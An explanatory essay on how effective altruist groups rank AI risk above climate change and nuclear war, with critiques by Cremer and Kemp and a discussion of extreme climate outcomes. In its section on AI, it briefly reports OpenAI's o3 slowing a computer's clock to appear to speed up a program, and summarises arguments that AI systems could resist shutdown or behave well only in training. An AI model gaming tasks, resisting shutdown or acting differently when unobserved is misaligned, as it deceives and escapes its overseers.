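# Why effective altruists rank AI above climate change and nuclear war, and what their critics say

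## How the rankings are made and why AI comes first

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It took shape around 2010, mainly among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States, and its early advice was about vaccines, malaria nets and other cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. Today its best-known organisations rank risks from advanced artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics above climate change and, in most respects, above nuclear war. In polls, by contrast, the general public regularly ranks climate change at or near the top of the world's problems.

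The two organisations that matter most to these rankings are 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours, founded in Oxford in 2011, advises people on careers. Coefficient Giving began as a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. On its page of top problems, 80,000 Hours lists Coefficient Giving among the bodies whose research and advice it mainly draws on, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent organisations would be.

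A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, often defined as one that kills at least 10% or 25% of humanity, from which recovery may be possible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A plague that killed a third of the world's people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

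### Three tests, applied at the margin

Both organisations rank problems by three criteria. Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem went away, neglectedness is how little others do about it, and tractability is how much extra effort would help. The criteria are meant to identify marginal value, which is the good that one more person or dollar would do, given what everyone else already does.

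80,000 Hours thinks in terms of a "world portfolio", an ideal spread of effort over all problems, and looks for the problems furthest below their ideal share. The lists are therefore not a plan for how society should divide its whole budget. In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, the 2024 post that moved climate change down the list, the organisation also wrote that climate change should get more resources than it does. It concedes that the list "would need to be totally different" if everyone took its advice. Coefficient Giving has historically budgeted in a similar way, trying to shift money between areas until the last dollar does about as much good in each, as its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

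The tests multiply, and the multiplication can be made exact. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation redefined solvability, its word for tractability, as the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Write S for the good of solving the whole problem, T for that percentage and R for the resources already going in. If every doubling of R solves the same further share T, the value of the next dollar is proportional to

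S × T ÷ R

The next dollar therefore does a tenth as much good in a field with ten times as much money. This rule of thumb can fail when a field is so empty that there is nobody to fund. In 2015, for example, Open Philanthropy hesitated to hire a geoengineering specialist because so few researchers and organisations worked on the subject.

### The record since 2014

AI has not always come first. In June 2014, Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* set natural disasters aside. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4% chance (0.9 to the power of 30) of surviving the roughly 300,000 years it has. Natural risks are therefore probably low, but this reasoning doesn't apply to nuclear weapons and biotechnology, which are only decades old. Berger ranked biosecurity first among the human-made risks, followed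 by research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by reflecting sunlight) and how to govern it. He tentatively put AI third because most AI researchers then saw little danger in powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them. In a note in the same post, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that the stakes were large enough to justify work on AI even if it had a low probability of having any effect.

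Nuclear weapons did not make the list. Berger did not think them less dangerous than the three that did, only more "crowded".

By early 2015 AI had moved up Open Philanthropy's ranking. Biosecurity still came first, but Open Philanthropy called it the most threatening risk "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". The change was prompted by a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, after which a wide range of experts signed an open letter agreeing that useful preparatory research could start. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to that research, which made the cause look both more respectable and less neglected. By 2016 Open Philanthropy's focus areas in catastrophic risk were biosecurity and AI.

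80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, its baseline assumptions that year made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area. In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved factory farming into its top group and moved climate change out, placing it alongside global health. The next revision, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (June 2025), added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize and keep control, and made nuclear weapons part of the broader problem of great power conflict.

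In its career guide, 80,000 Hours now names three "nearly tied" top problems: loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change follow. Alongside these, it lists newer and more speculative problems, most of them about AI. In April 2025 it stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to transformative AI. It warns that its views on those problems are unlikely to stay current, so the lower half of the list is in effect a record of past research.

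Coefficient Giving does not publish a table like this, so its ranking has to be inferred from its spending. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* names AI and bioengineering as the organisation's two main concerns in this field. Each has its own fund, and a third fund, which has given over $400 million, supports research and training that apply to both. An Open Philanthropy menu from mid-2025 lists no climate or nuclear programme among its focus areas. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, and its giving to technical AI safety rose to $157 million, from $46 million in 2024. Biosecurity is smaller, with a total of over $260 million across all years, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*.

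Coefficient Giving puts AI and pandemics ahead of other catastrophes, but not ahead of every cause, and it still funds work to help the poor. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced new money for malaria and other global health work that brings the commitment for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion.

### The case in its holders' terms

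The argument in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, starts with future generations. They cannot vote or buy things, so politics and markets neglect them. There may also be a great many of them. The Earth should stay habitable for more than 100 million years, which is long enough for a million generations at one per century. This reasoning underlies longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

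The ranking relies heavily on a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose one nuclear war kills 99% of people and civilisation recovers, while another kills everyone. The second war kills about 80 million more of the nearly 8 billion people alive today, which makes it about 1% worse if only they count, but it also prevents all future generations from existing. Anyone who gives weight to those generations will focus less on how many people a disaster would hurt and more on how likely it is to cause extinction or permanently end civilisation. Climate change ranks lower by that measure. 80,000 Hours expects it to be hugely destructive but sees nothing in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to suggest that it would end civilisation, a reading that Luke Kemp and colleagues dispute.

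Engineered pandemics score higher on the same question. According to the guide, a pandemic that kills over 100 million people in the next century is about as likely as a large nuclear war or warming above 6°C. But an engineered pathogen could be far worse than any natural one, and might kill over 90% of humanity. The tools also get cheaper every year, and AI may make them easier to use, as the funder's biosecurity team warned in *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, its 2026 call for projects. Funders can also pay for fairly concrete measures, such as routine sequencing of waste water to spot new germs, stockpiles of protective equipment, and ultraviolet lights that sterilise indoor air.

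The argument about AI has more steps. Unlike earlier technologies, which did one thing well, a general AI could learn any task, including AI research, and so speed up its own development. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford group Forethought, that automated research would most likely produce three years of progress in one. General AI also seems to be getting closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for human-level general AI fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five. Berger put AI third in 2014 and says he long doubted that the work was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. But in the March 2026 letter, he wrote that continued fast progress now looks like "the default path".

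Capable AI could be dangerous because developers cannot write motives directly into a modern system. They reward behaviour that looks right, and a system can learn to look right by other means: asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 model slowed the computer's clock instead. A system trained to pursue long-term goals also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would stop it from reaching them, whatever they are. And if it can tell when it is in training, it may behave well there and differently afterwards. 80,000 Hours concludes that people could lose control for good. It adds that even if this problem were solved, an army of obedient machines would free dictators from their need for soldiers who will obey them.

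In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers that the guide cites, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 5%. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation.

That last sum includes no future people, so it helps show how much the ranking depends on longtermism. According to 80,000 Hours, someone who cared about neither future generations nor animals, but who expected transformative AI by 2030, would plausibly still rank AI and biological risks highest. If they also rejected the AI forecast, they would probably rank global health first. So, at least for readers who accept the forecast, it contributes more to AI's top ranking than the million generations do.

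### Ord's numbers

The best-known attempt to put probabilities on these risks side by side is by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years are:

| Risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
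| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |

These estimates are Ord's considered judgement, not the output of a model. He offers them as orders of magnitude that could easily be off by a factor of three either way. In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen since the book.

People who share the framework can still reach very different estimates. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of extinction directly from climate change below 1 in 1,000,000, a thousand times lower than Ord's climate figure. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Ord counts every kind of existential catastrophe, while the 80,000 Hours figure covers only direct extinction and excludes, for instance, a war that warming helped to start. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to both the values and the probabilities.

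### Neglectedness, worked through

Neglectedness looks like the most objective of the three tests because it is measured by counting money. The career guide puts climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year and spending on worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. On those figures, the S × T ÷ R rule implies that an extra dollar for climate does as much good as an extra dollar for pandemics only if climate scores over 160 times higher on scale times tractability, which few people would claim.

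Yet 80,000 Hours has published several versions of this comparison, and they differ enormously.

| What is counted | Climate | Pandemics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance against worst-case pandemic work (career guide) | $1.6 trillion | under $10 billion | over 160 |
| Philanthropy only (career guide) | $6–10 billion | $1 billion | 6 to 10 |
| All climate finance against all biosecurity funding (2024 post) | $1.265 trillion | about $125 billion, implied | about 10 |
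| Prevention of engineered pandemics (current problems page) | not given | $1–2 billion | about 500 |

The highest figure is about 80 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from what each row counts as part of the problem. The first row compares everything spent on climate with spending on only the most extreme part of pandemic work. Much of the $1.6 trillion is also investment in things like solar farms and electric cars, made in expectation of a return, and it is not obvious that such money crowds out a researcher or a campaigner. Counting climate spending more narrowly could even reverse the result. In 2014 Berger found that only about $10 million a year was going into solar geoengineering research worldwide, while the US government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012.

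The choice of line does not change the ranking if Ord's probabilities are the measure of scale. Ord gives engineered pandemics about 33 times the existential risk of climate change, so even at the lowest ratio, 6, climate work would have to be about 200 times more tractable to tie. 80,000 Hours grants that climate change is plausibly the more tractable of the major risks, because emissions are easy to measure and several policies have visibly worked, but an advantage that large is hard to believe. For readers who do not accept Ord's probabilities, it matters a great deal whether climate work has to make up for a ratio of 6 or of 500.

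The same rule applies to AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work to reduce risks from AI, compared with millions who work on climate change or global health. About 1,000 of them research AI alignment and control, and only tens work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power. But funding is growing fast. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety grants in a single year. If the whole field's funding also tripled, the next dollar would be worth a third as much unless the work had become more tractable. Berger's letter argues that it had, because better models made experiments more useful and the main shortage had shifted from promising ideas to funding and talent. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported Berger's projection that wealth from AI companies would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if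 OpenAI and Anthropic went public. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic did so in November 2026. Only some of that money would go to AI safety, but a twentieth of it would be $2 billion a year.

### Are nuclear weapons still "crowded"?

Berger passed over nuclear weapons in 2014 because they already received tens of millions of dollars a year in philanthropic money, while every other catastrophic risk except climate change received single-digit millions. That reason is weaker now. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest private funder of nuclear work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, and one funder's grants for a single branch of AI safety came to $157 million in 2025. If tens of millions made a field crowded in 2014, AI safety is crowded now, and nuclear philanthropy is not obviously crowded.

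The case for ranking AI higher must then rest on scale, where Ord's figures give AI a lead of 100 to 1. That lead shrinks once neglectedness is counted. Assume, for illustration, that nuclear philanthropy is $50 million a year. A chart in 80,000 Hours' career guide puts spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion, 20 times as much, which would cut AI's lead at the margin from 100 to 5. Counting only Coefficient Giving's $157 million on the AI side, the lead would be about 30. If the two problems are equally tractable, AI stays ahead with either spending figure. But a reader who thought Ord's AI estimate was ten times too high would rank nuclear weapons ahead of AI using the $1 billion figure, and still behind it using the $157 million figure.

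80,000 Hours does now argue from the scale of each risk. In 2024 it listed nuclear weapons among the "smaller existential risks", roughly level with factory farming and below dangers such as AI, for which it thought a chance of catastrophe of several per cent or more was plausible. The next year it merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict. This made practical sense, since the worst nuclear scenarios are wars between great powers, but it also removed the separate entry where readers could have tracked changes in how neglected nuclear weapons were.

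Heavy government spending on nuclear security may not explain why it ranks below AI. Governments also spent heavily on biosecurity, but Berger ranked it first in 2014 because a little private money might steer a great deal of public money. The same could be true of nuclear weapons.

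## Cremer and Kemp's case against the method

One of the most widely discussed critiques of these rankings came from within the field that supplies their probabilities. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Democratising Risk*, their preprint of December 2021, argued that the study of existential risk was not yet fit for purpose and might even add to the danger (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They kept the title and the main arguments when the paper became a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

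Neither author wants the study of extinction to stop. Cremer (2021) wrote that both of them were longtermists, though probably "not the techno utopian kind", in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, a cluster of ideas that goes back to Bostrom's work in the early 2000s. It has three parts. Transhumanism holds that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human, such as enhanced bodies or digital minds. Total utilitarianism holds that actions should be judged by the total well-being they produce, no matter who enjoys it or when. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best expected effect on the long-run future.

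Together these ideas make the future enormously valuable. Bostrom estimated that our descendants could run about 10³⁸ conscious simulations per century in our supercluster of galaxies alone if they turned celestial bodies into computers. He also counted a permanent plateau in technology as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

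Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept this. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians of every kind. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because any moral theory the field had picked would be a minority view among philosophers. Cremer and Kemp object that researchers in the field speak for all of humanity but rely on one unusual set of values when nobody knows which set is right. They do not claim that unpopular values are false.

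The ranking of AI may not depend on these values, though. If only people living this century count, and AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion of them, the expected toll is 80 million deaths. According to 80,000 Hours, about 10 million people in poorer countries die every year of illnesses that are cheap to prevent or manage, which would come to a billion over a century if nothing changed. By scale alone, global health ranks about 12 times higher than AI. But at least 100 times as many people work on global health, so AI ranks about 8 times higher overall if the two problems are equally tractable. They may well not be, because health workers know how to prevent malaria, while nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI is safe.

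The comparison also depends on timing. If the whole 1% fell within the next ten years, it would be 80 million deaths against 100 million, nearly a tie before accounting for neglectedness. This helps explain why 80,000 Hours's claim that AI could remain the top priority without counting future generations depends on transformative AI arriving by about 2030.

Even a slight concern for the future has a large effect. One reader of Cremer's post imagined somebody with no interest in transhumanism who wants 8 billion ordinary people to keep living on Earth for 100,000 years. This person gives future generations 1% of the weight of the present one. At 80 years a life, that future holds about 10 trillion people. At 1% weight, they count as much as 100 billion present people, or 12 times everyone alive today, enough to cancel global health's lead in scale.

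So AI can rank first without appeal to digital minds, total utilitarianism or strong longtermism, but only if the probability of it killing everyone is high enough. If that probability is 0.1%, and only people living this century count, AI falls slightly behind global health even if the two are equally tractable. The dispute is then about how anyone could know whether the probability is 1% or 0.1%.

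Cremer and Kemp would like researchers to work on such probabilities separately from ethics. One group of studies would cover what makes global catastrophes and extinction more likely, and another would cover how bad extinction would be and what kinds of society are worth having. People can agree that extinction is bad without agreeing why. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, objects to the suffering and trauma it could cause, not to the loss of people who would never be born. Separating the two kinds of research would make probability estimates easier to check, but it could not produce a ranking, because anyone choosing between a small chance of extinction and a larger chance of losing a tenth of humanity has to decide how much worse extinction is.

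### Potential and expected value

Later definitions of existential risk dropped Bostrom's reference to technological maturity. Toby Ord writes of the destruction of humanity's "long-term potential", and another definition refers to losing a large fraction of expected value. Cremer and Kemp find these too vague for an assessment that somebody else could repeat. The definitions don't specify how large the fraction must be or how sure we must be that the loss is permanent, so two researchers could agree on all the facts and still produce different lists of risks. This partly explains the gap between Ord's estimate for climate change and the much lower one from 80,000 Hours.

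They also think Ord's plan for humanity is circular. Ord wants us to reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what our potential is. But if an existential risk is a threat to our potential, we need some idea of that potential before we can tell which risks to reduce. Cremer and Kemp grant that almost everyone would reject some futures, above all extinction, but they expect much less agreement about others. They ask, for instance, why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should find a long future without industry abhorrent. A commenter on the forum answered that almost half of all children would die in such a world.

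Another commenter liked the idea of replacing "existential risk" with the more precise "extinction risk", but doubted that the change would affect many decisions, since people disagree about probabilities mainly because they disagree about how the world will unfold. That reply was fair when the list was mostly about things that might kill everyone, but it is weaker now that 80,000 Hours counts AI-enabled concentration of power among its top three problems. A permanent dictatorship need not kill anybody, so a list of extinction risks would leave it out, and a list of existential risks includes it only on some view of what a good future requires. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral theories reject, which would surely include a worldwide tyranny.

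### Speculation and long odds

The paper's most direct attack on the ranking is that claims about AI are harder to check against evidence than claims about climate. Climate scientists have decades of measurements and models, which limit what anyone can plausibly say about warming. In 2021 nobody had comparable data on advanced AI, because nobody had built it. A researcher who asks "could this kill everyone?" can therefore tell a complete story about AI without contradicting any data, but a similar story about climate would soon conflict with known facts. Cremer and Kemp write that a field that searches for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They also object that Ord's estimate for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, whose answers they consider doubtful evidence.

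The bias is real, but correcting for it would not establish where AI should rank. A lack of data is a reason to treat an estimate as uncertain rather than to lower it. Someone who ignored every danger without a track record would have ignored nuclear weapons in 1944.

Cremer and Kemp object more deeply to expected value, the usual tool for such cases, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. It works well for an insurer with thousands of similar claims. With existential risks, the probabilities are guesses and the values are disputed, but the result can look more scientific than either input.

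Very large values cause a further problem, illustrated by a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is honest makes the offer worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, so Pascal should hand over the wallet. However much Pascal doubts him, the stranger can outweigh the doubt with a bigger promise. Bostrom likewise multiplied a tiny probability by a huge value. He supposed a 1% chance that the future could hold some 10⁵⁴ people, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point was worth more than saving a billion lives.

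Defenders usually answer that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Cremer and Kemp call this a side-step, since it leaves open what to do about risks that are tiny. But for the ranking of AI, it is the right answer if the probabilities are accurate. The calculations above used a probability of 1% and counted no future people. The probabilities do become tiny when we consider one person's contribution. A career that cut the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would almost certainly make no difference, yet it would save 80 present lives in expectation.

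Cremer and Kemp suggest a simple threshold or plausibility test to keep improbable risks from taking up the field's attention. John Halstead objected on the forum that such a threshold would also rule out voting, since one vote in most American states has less than a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. He added that Bostrom and other supporters of the approach had themselves drawn attention to Pascal's mugging and were doing most of the research on it. Both points are good, but they don't solve the problem. 80,000 Hours says that one of the most controversial assumptions behind its ranking is its openness to considering problems where it is unsure whether work has much effect.

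### Evidence on AI since 2021

Researchers can now test systems that write software and carry out long tasks, instead of arguing about a machine that nobody has built. Some of these systems have behaved as theorists predicted, as when o3 slowed the computer's clock. Such examples support one step in the argument for AI risk, the claim that training can produce goals its designers did not intend. They provide little evidence about whether a system could take control from people and keep it, so they can't settle whether the chance of extinction this century is nearer 1% or 0.1%. But they do weaken the charge that the case for AI risk is pure speculation.

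### Stopping dangerous technology

Cremer and Kemp ask why so few people in the field propose stopping new technology if most of the danger comes from it. *The Precipice* recommends research on aligned AI over delaying or halting AI development, even though Ord thinks AI is the largest risk. They suspect the reason is technological determinism, the belief that whatever can be built will be. As a counterexample, they cite the 1976 convention banning hostile modification of the environment, which seems to have curtailed research on weather weapons after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon in Vietnam.

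The field's usual alternative to a ban is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear why this should be easier. A forum commenter called Rubi described that sentence as "egregious" because the paper did not present the case for the policy. Part of that case is that one laboratory can develop a defence on its own, while a ban on AI has to hold in every country able to build it. Another commenter doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up a technology with military and economic advantages unless some form of global governance made them. AI is also far more profitable than weather weapons were, so the 1976 convention is encouraging but not a close precedent.

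Cremer and Kemp are also wary of global enforcement. Their main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might by default destroy civilisation. Bostrom's suggested protections include worldwide surveillance, perhaps with wearable cameras and microphones for everyone. Cremer and Kemp fear that autocrats would welcome such proposals. Several readers objected that Bostrom had presented the hypothesis as uncertain and discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer replied that Bostrom had also published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that what readers took from it mattered more than what he intended.

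The charge that nobody proposes to stop AI is now out of date. Even at the time, one commenter said he had regularly seen such proposals in the community, though another asked whether any were public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The institute's concerns are close to those of effective altruism, but it does not speak for the movement. 80,000 Hours describes its work as helping people with "safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI", which presupposes that the transition is coming.

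### Who decides

Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich people pay for much of it. By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity. It had also given over $14 million to Cremer's institute. They call the field elitist in the political theorist Hélène Landemore's sense, meaning that it gives influence over decisions to people unlikely to be chosen by a random draw from the population.

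Cremer and Kemp propose deliberative democracy, in which a varied group of citizens hears evidence, debates it and then decides, for example by vote. They give three reasons. The first is that the future belongs to everyone. The second is that diverse groups can solve problems better than more uniform groups of more capable people, as models by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggest. The third is that voters are unlikely to approve a plan that sacrifices a large share of them for a distant utopia.

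Critics on the forum replied that majorities have often been badly wrong. A few centuries ago most people held views about women, animals and other races that we now find abhorrent, and reformers such as Jeremy Bentham did not wait for their consent. The results in favour of group judgement also hold only if people's errors do not all lean the same way. A commenter who defended much of the paper thought that democratic control of funding would be "fundamentally incompatible with finding neglected causes". That is nearly true by definition, because neglected causes are those to which most people and governments give little, and a fund that followed majority opinion would tend to favour causes that are already well supported.

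This objection works less well against what the paper proposes. Cremer answered that the paper never suggested replacing experts with citizens, and its recommendation is mainly about policies, which assemblies would examine before governments adopted them. The case for such review is good when a measure would bind everyone, as worldwide surveillance or a halt to AI would, but much weaker when a donor wants to fund unfashionable research.

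80,000 Hours has been open about how it chooses its list of top problems. Its *Research process and principles* says that a "point person" gathers views from staff and outside advisers, then makes a judgement call because no formula exists for combining them. Arden, the staff member who had this job, explained on the forum that there was no voting, that the surveys of advisers were unpublished, and that her own views could be expected to have "an outsized influence". Earlier versions of the list also strongly affected the result. 80,000 Hours used to publish numerical scores, but dropped them because the estimates behind them were not really driving its views and the numbers looked more precise than they were. Cremer and Kemp make much the same complaint about expected value.

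Most of 80,000 Hours' advisers share its worldview, and its biggest funder is Coefficient Giving. The organisation admits that if that worldview were deeply mistaken, "it'd likely be hard for us to find out and course correct". In June 2025 it removed global priorities research and better institutional decision-making from its main list. It said the change was for clarity and that it still valued such work, but these are the fields most likely to produce a challenge to the ranking.

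As an alternative to an assembly, one forum commenter suggested testing for this kind of error by asking a random group of citizens to allocate Open Philanthropy's budget for existential risk after hearing from its researchers. A critic of the paper expected the citizens to cut funding for AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. Even a non-binding result would be informative, because if well-briefed citizens rejected the ranking, their reasons would show whether they disputed the values, the probabilities or the whole approach.

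### How the field received the paper

In her post, Cremer called the paper the most emotionally draining she and Kemp had ever written. It had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She said that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She did not know whether that fear was justified.

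The funders who replied said it was not. William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, offered to fund critical work. Another commenter wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, a grant-making body, said the organization also wanted to pay for critiques. These quick, public commitments don't refute Cremer's account, because a researcher worried about the next grant may keep quiet whether or not the funder would mind.

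Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of longtermism, later said on Twitter that they had co-authored an earlier version of the paper. Some readers thought this might explain the hostility and that Cremer and Kemp should have mentioned it. Cremer answered that Torres had worked with Kemp on a very early draft, that the three had parted over its tone and content, and that the reactions she described came after the paper had become an entirely different one.

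Other readers thought the paper tried to do too much. Rubi found it "poorly argued", with too many claims supported by only a citation or two and too little attention to obvious replies. Cremer said that it should be read like a research agenda and that a critique of a whole approach had to be broad. That defence is reasonable for the paper's many open questions but less convincing on democracy, where Cremer and Kemp take a firm position and say little about how an assembly of living voters would represent the future generations whose interests are in dispute.

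## How bad climate change could get

80,000 Hours and Luke Kemp agree that climate change will do enormous harm, but they disagree about how much scientists know about the worst outcomes. That disagreement matters a great deal for a ranking based on extinction risk.

### The forecast behind the ranking

When 80,000 Hours moved climate change down its list in 2024, it expected about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100 if governments kept their current policies, and most likely about 2.1°C if they also met their pledges. Ten years earlier, the projection under existing policies was about 3.9°C. Most of the drop came from stronger climate laws and cheaper solar panels and batteries.

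Projections of deaths vary widely. The World Health Organization projected 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. R. Daniel Bressler estimated 9 million in total by 2100 with 2.4°C of warming and 83 million with 4.1°C. The most extreme run of his model gave nearly 300 million. He counted only deaths from heat, so floods, failed harvests and civil unrest would add to the toll. The Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of countries heavily exposed to warming, projected 3.4 million deaths a year by 2100 if emissions went unchecked. 80,000 Hours judged these projected tolls roughly comparable to those of major health problems such as malaria, tuberculosis and air pollution.

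Economists' estimates vary just as widely. Models that add up the damage sector by sector suggest that 2°C to 3.5°C of warming would leave the world economy 1–10% smaller than it would otherwise be. Models that extrapolate from the effects of past weather suggest a loss of about 20%, but they are fragile. A reanalysis of one prominent model gave results ranging from an 84% loss to a 359% gain. All these losses are measured against a future economy that is richer than today's. In the slowest-growing scenario of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), income per person doubles, so even after a 20% loss the average person would be 60% richer than now. Many of the poorest people would do much worse than that average.

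### How 80,000 Hours reached one in a million

None of these figures comes close to human extinction. 80,000 Hours' profile *Climate change* estimates the chance that warming alone could kill everyone, starting from a deliberately extreme case in which people burn all the fossil fuel they could ever recover. That would release nearly 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon and raise carbon dioxide to about 2,000 parts per million, from 415 when the profile appeared. The most likely warming would be around 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9°C. A disputed model suggests that the clouds shading the oceans could also break up at about 1,300 parts per million, which would add 8°C.

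80,000 Hours estimates that the world could plausibly warm by at most about 13°C before people had time to adapt. Working outdoors in the tropics would then be impossible for most of the year. One expert it consulted guessed that hundreds of millions of people would die, mainly from drought and failed harvests. 80,000 Hours still concludes that humanity would survive, because much of the land would stay cool enough to live on, and most land would remain above water even if all the polar ice melted and the sea rose by 80 metres.

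Finally, 80,000 Hours considers what scientists may have missed. It expects these unknowns mostly to cancel out, because the IPCC thinks it unlikely that all its separate lines of evidence on warming err in the same direction. 80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of warming severe enough to cause extinction directly is below 1 in 1,000,000.

That reasoning works better for temperature than for harm, because equally likely errors in the two directions can differ in how much harm they do. On Bressler's figures, warming of 4.1°C instead of the expected 2.4°C would add 74 million deaths, while warming of less than 2.4°C would prevent at most 9 million.

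John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), a book-length report written as research for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, reaches a similar conclusion, mainly on the grounds that cleaner technology and better policy have made the worst emissions unlikely. Halstead puts the chance of 4°C of warming at around 5% on current policy, and the chance of 6°C, once above 10%, at well below 1%. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable, would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than the recoverable fossil fuels could produce. The Earth has also been at least 17°C warmer several times without losing all life.

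Halstead built several models of how climate change could directly cause extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. That ceiling is ten times the one 80,000 Hours chose, which suggests how much these estimates depend on judgement.

Direct extinction may be the wrong thing to argue about. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the *climate change problem profile*, one reader found the focus on direct extinction odd because "essentially no serious researcher" thinks such an outcome at all likely. 80,000 Hours guesses that climate change adds something like 1 in 10,000 to other existential risks, for instance by making war between great powers more likely. By its figures, about 99% of the existential risk from climate change is indirect. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is about 1 in 100,000.

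### What "Climate Endgame" claims

*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Kemp, Xu and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, argues that scientists have barely studied how climate change might lead to collapse or extinction, though it does not claim that either is likely. The IPCC has noted that few estimates exist of the total damage from warming of 3°C or more. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 (9%) discussed extreme health effects or wider disruption such as famine and conflict. Kemp and colleagues blame this neglect on the attention that the Paris Agreement drew to 1.5°C and 2°C, and on a culture of avoiding drama among scientists.

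The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" defines extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, for four reasons. Warming that high is well above the targets governments have agreed to. All five of the IPCC's broad "reasons for concern" already reach high or very high risk between 2°C and 3°C. Self-amplifying changes become much more likely, which could make it impossible to limit warming to 3°C. The effects also become far more uncertain.

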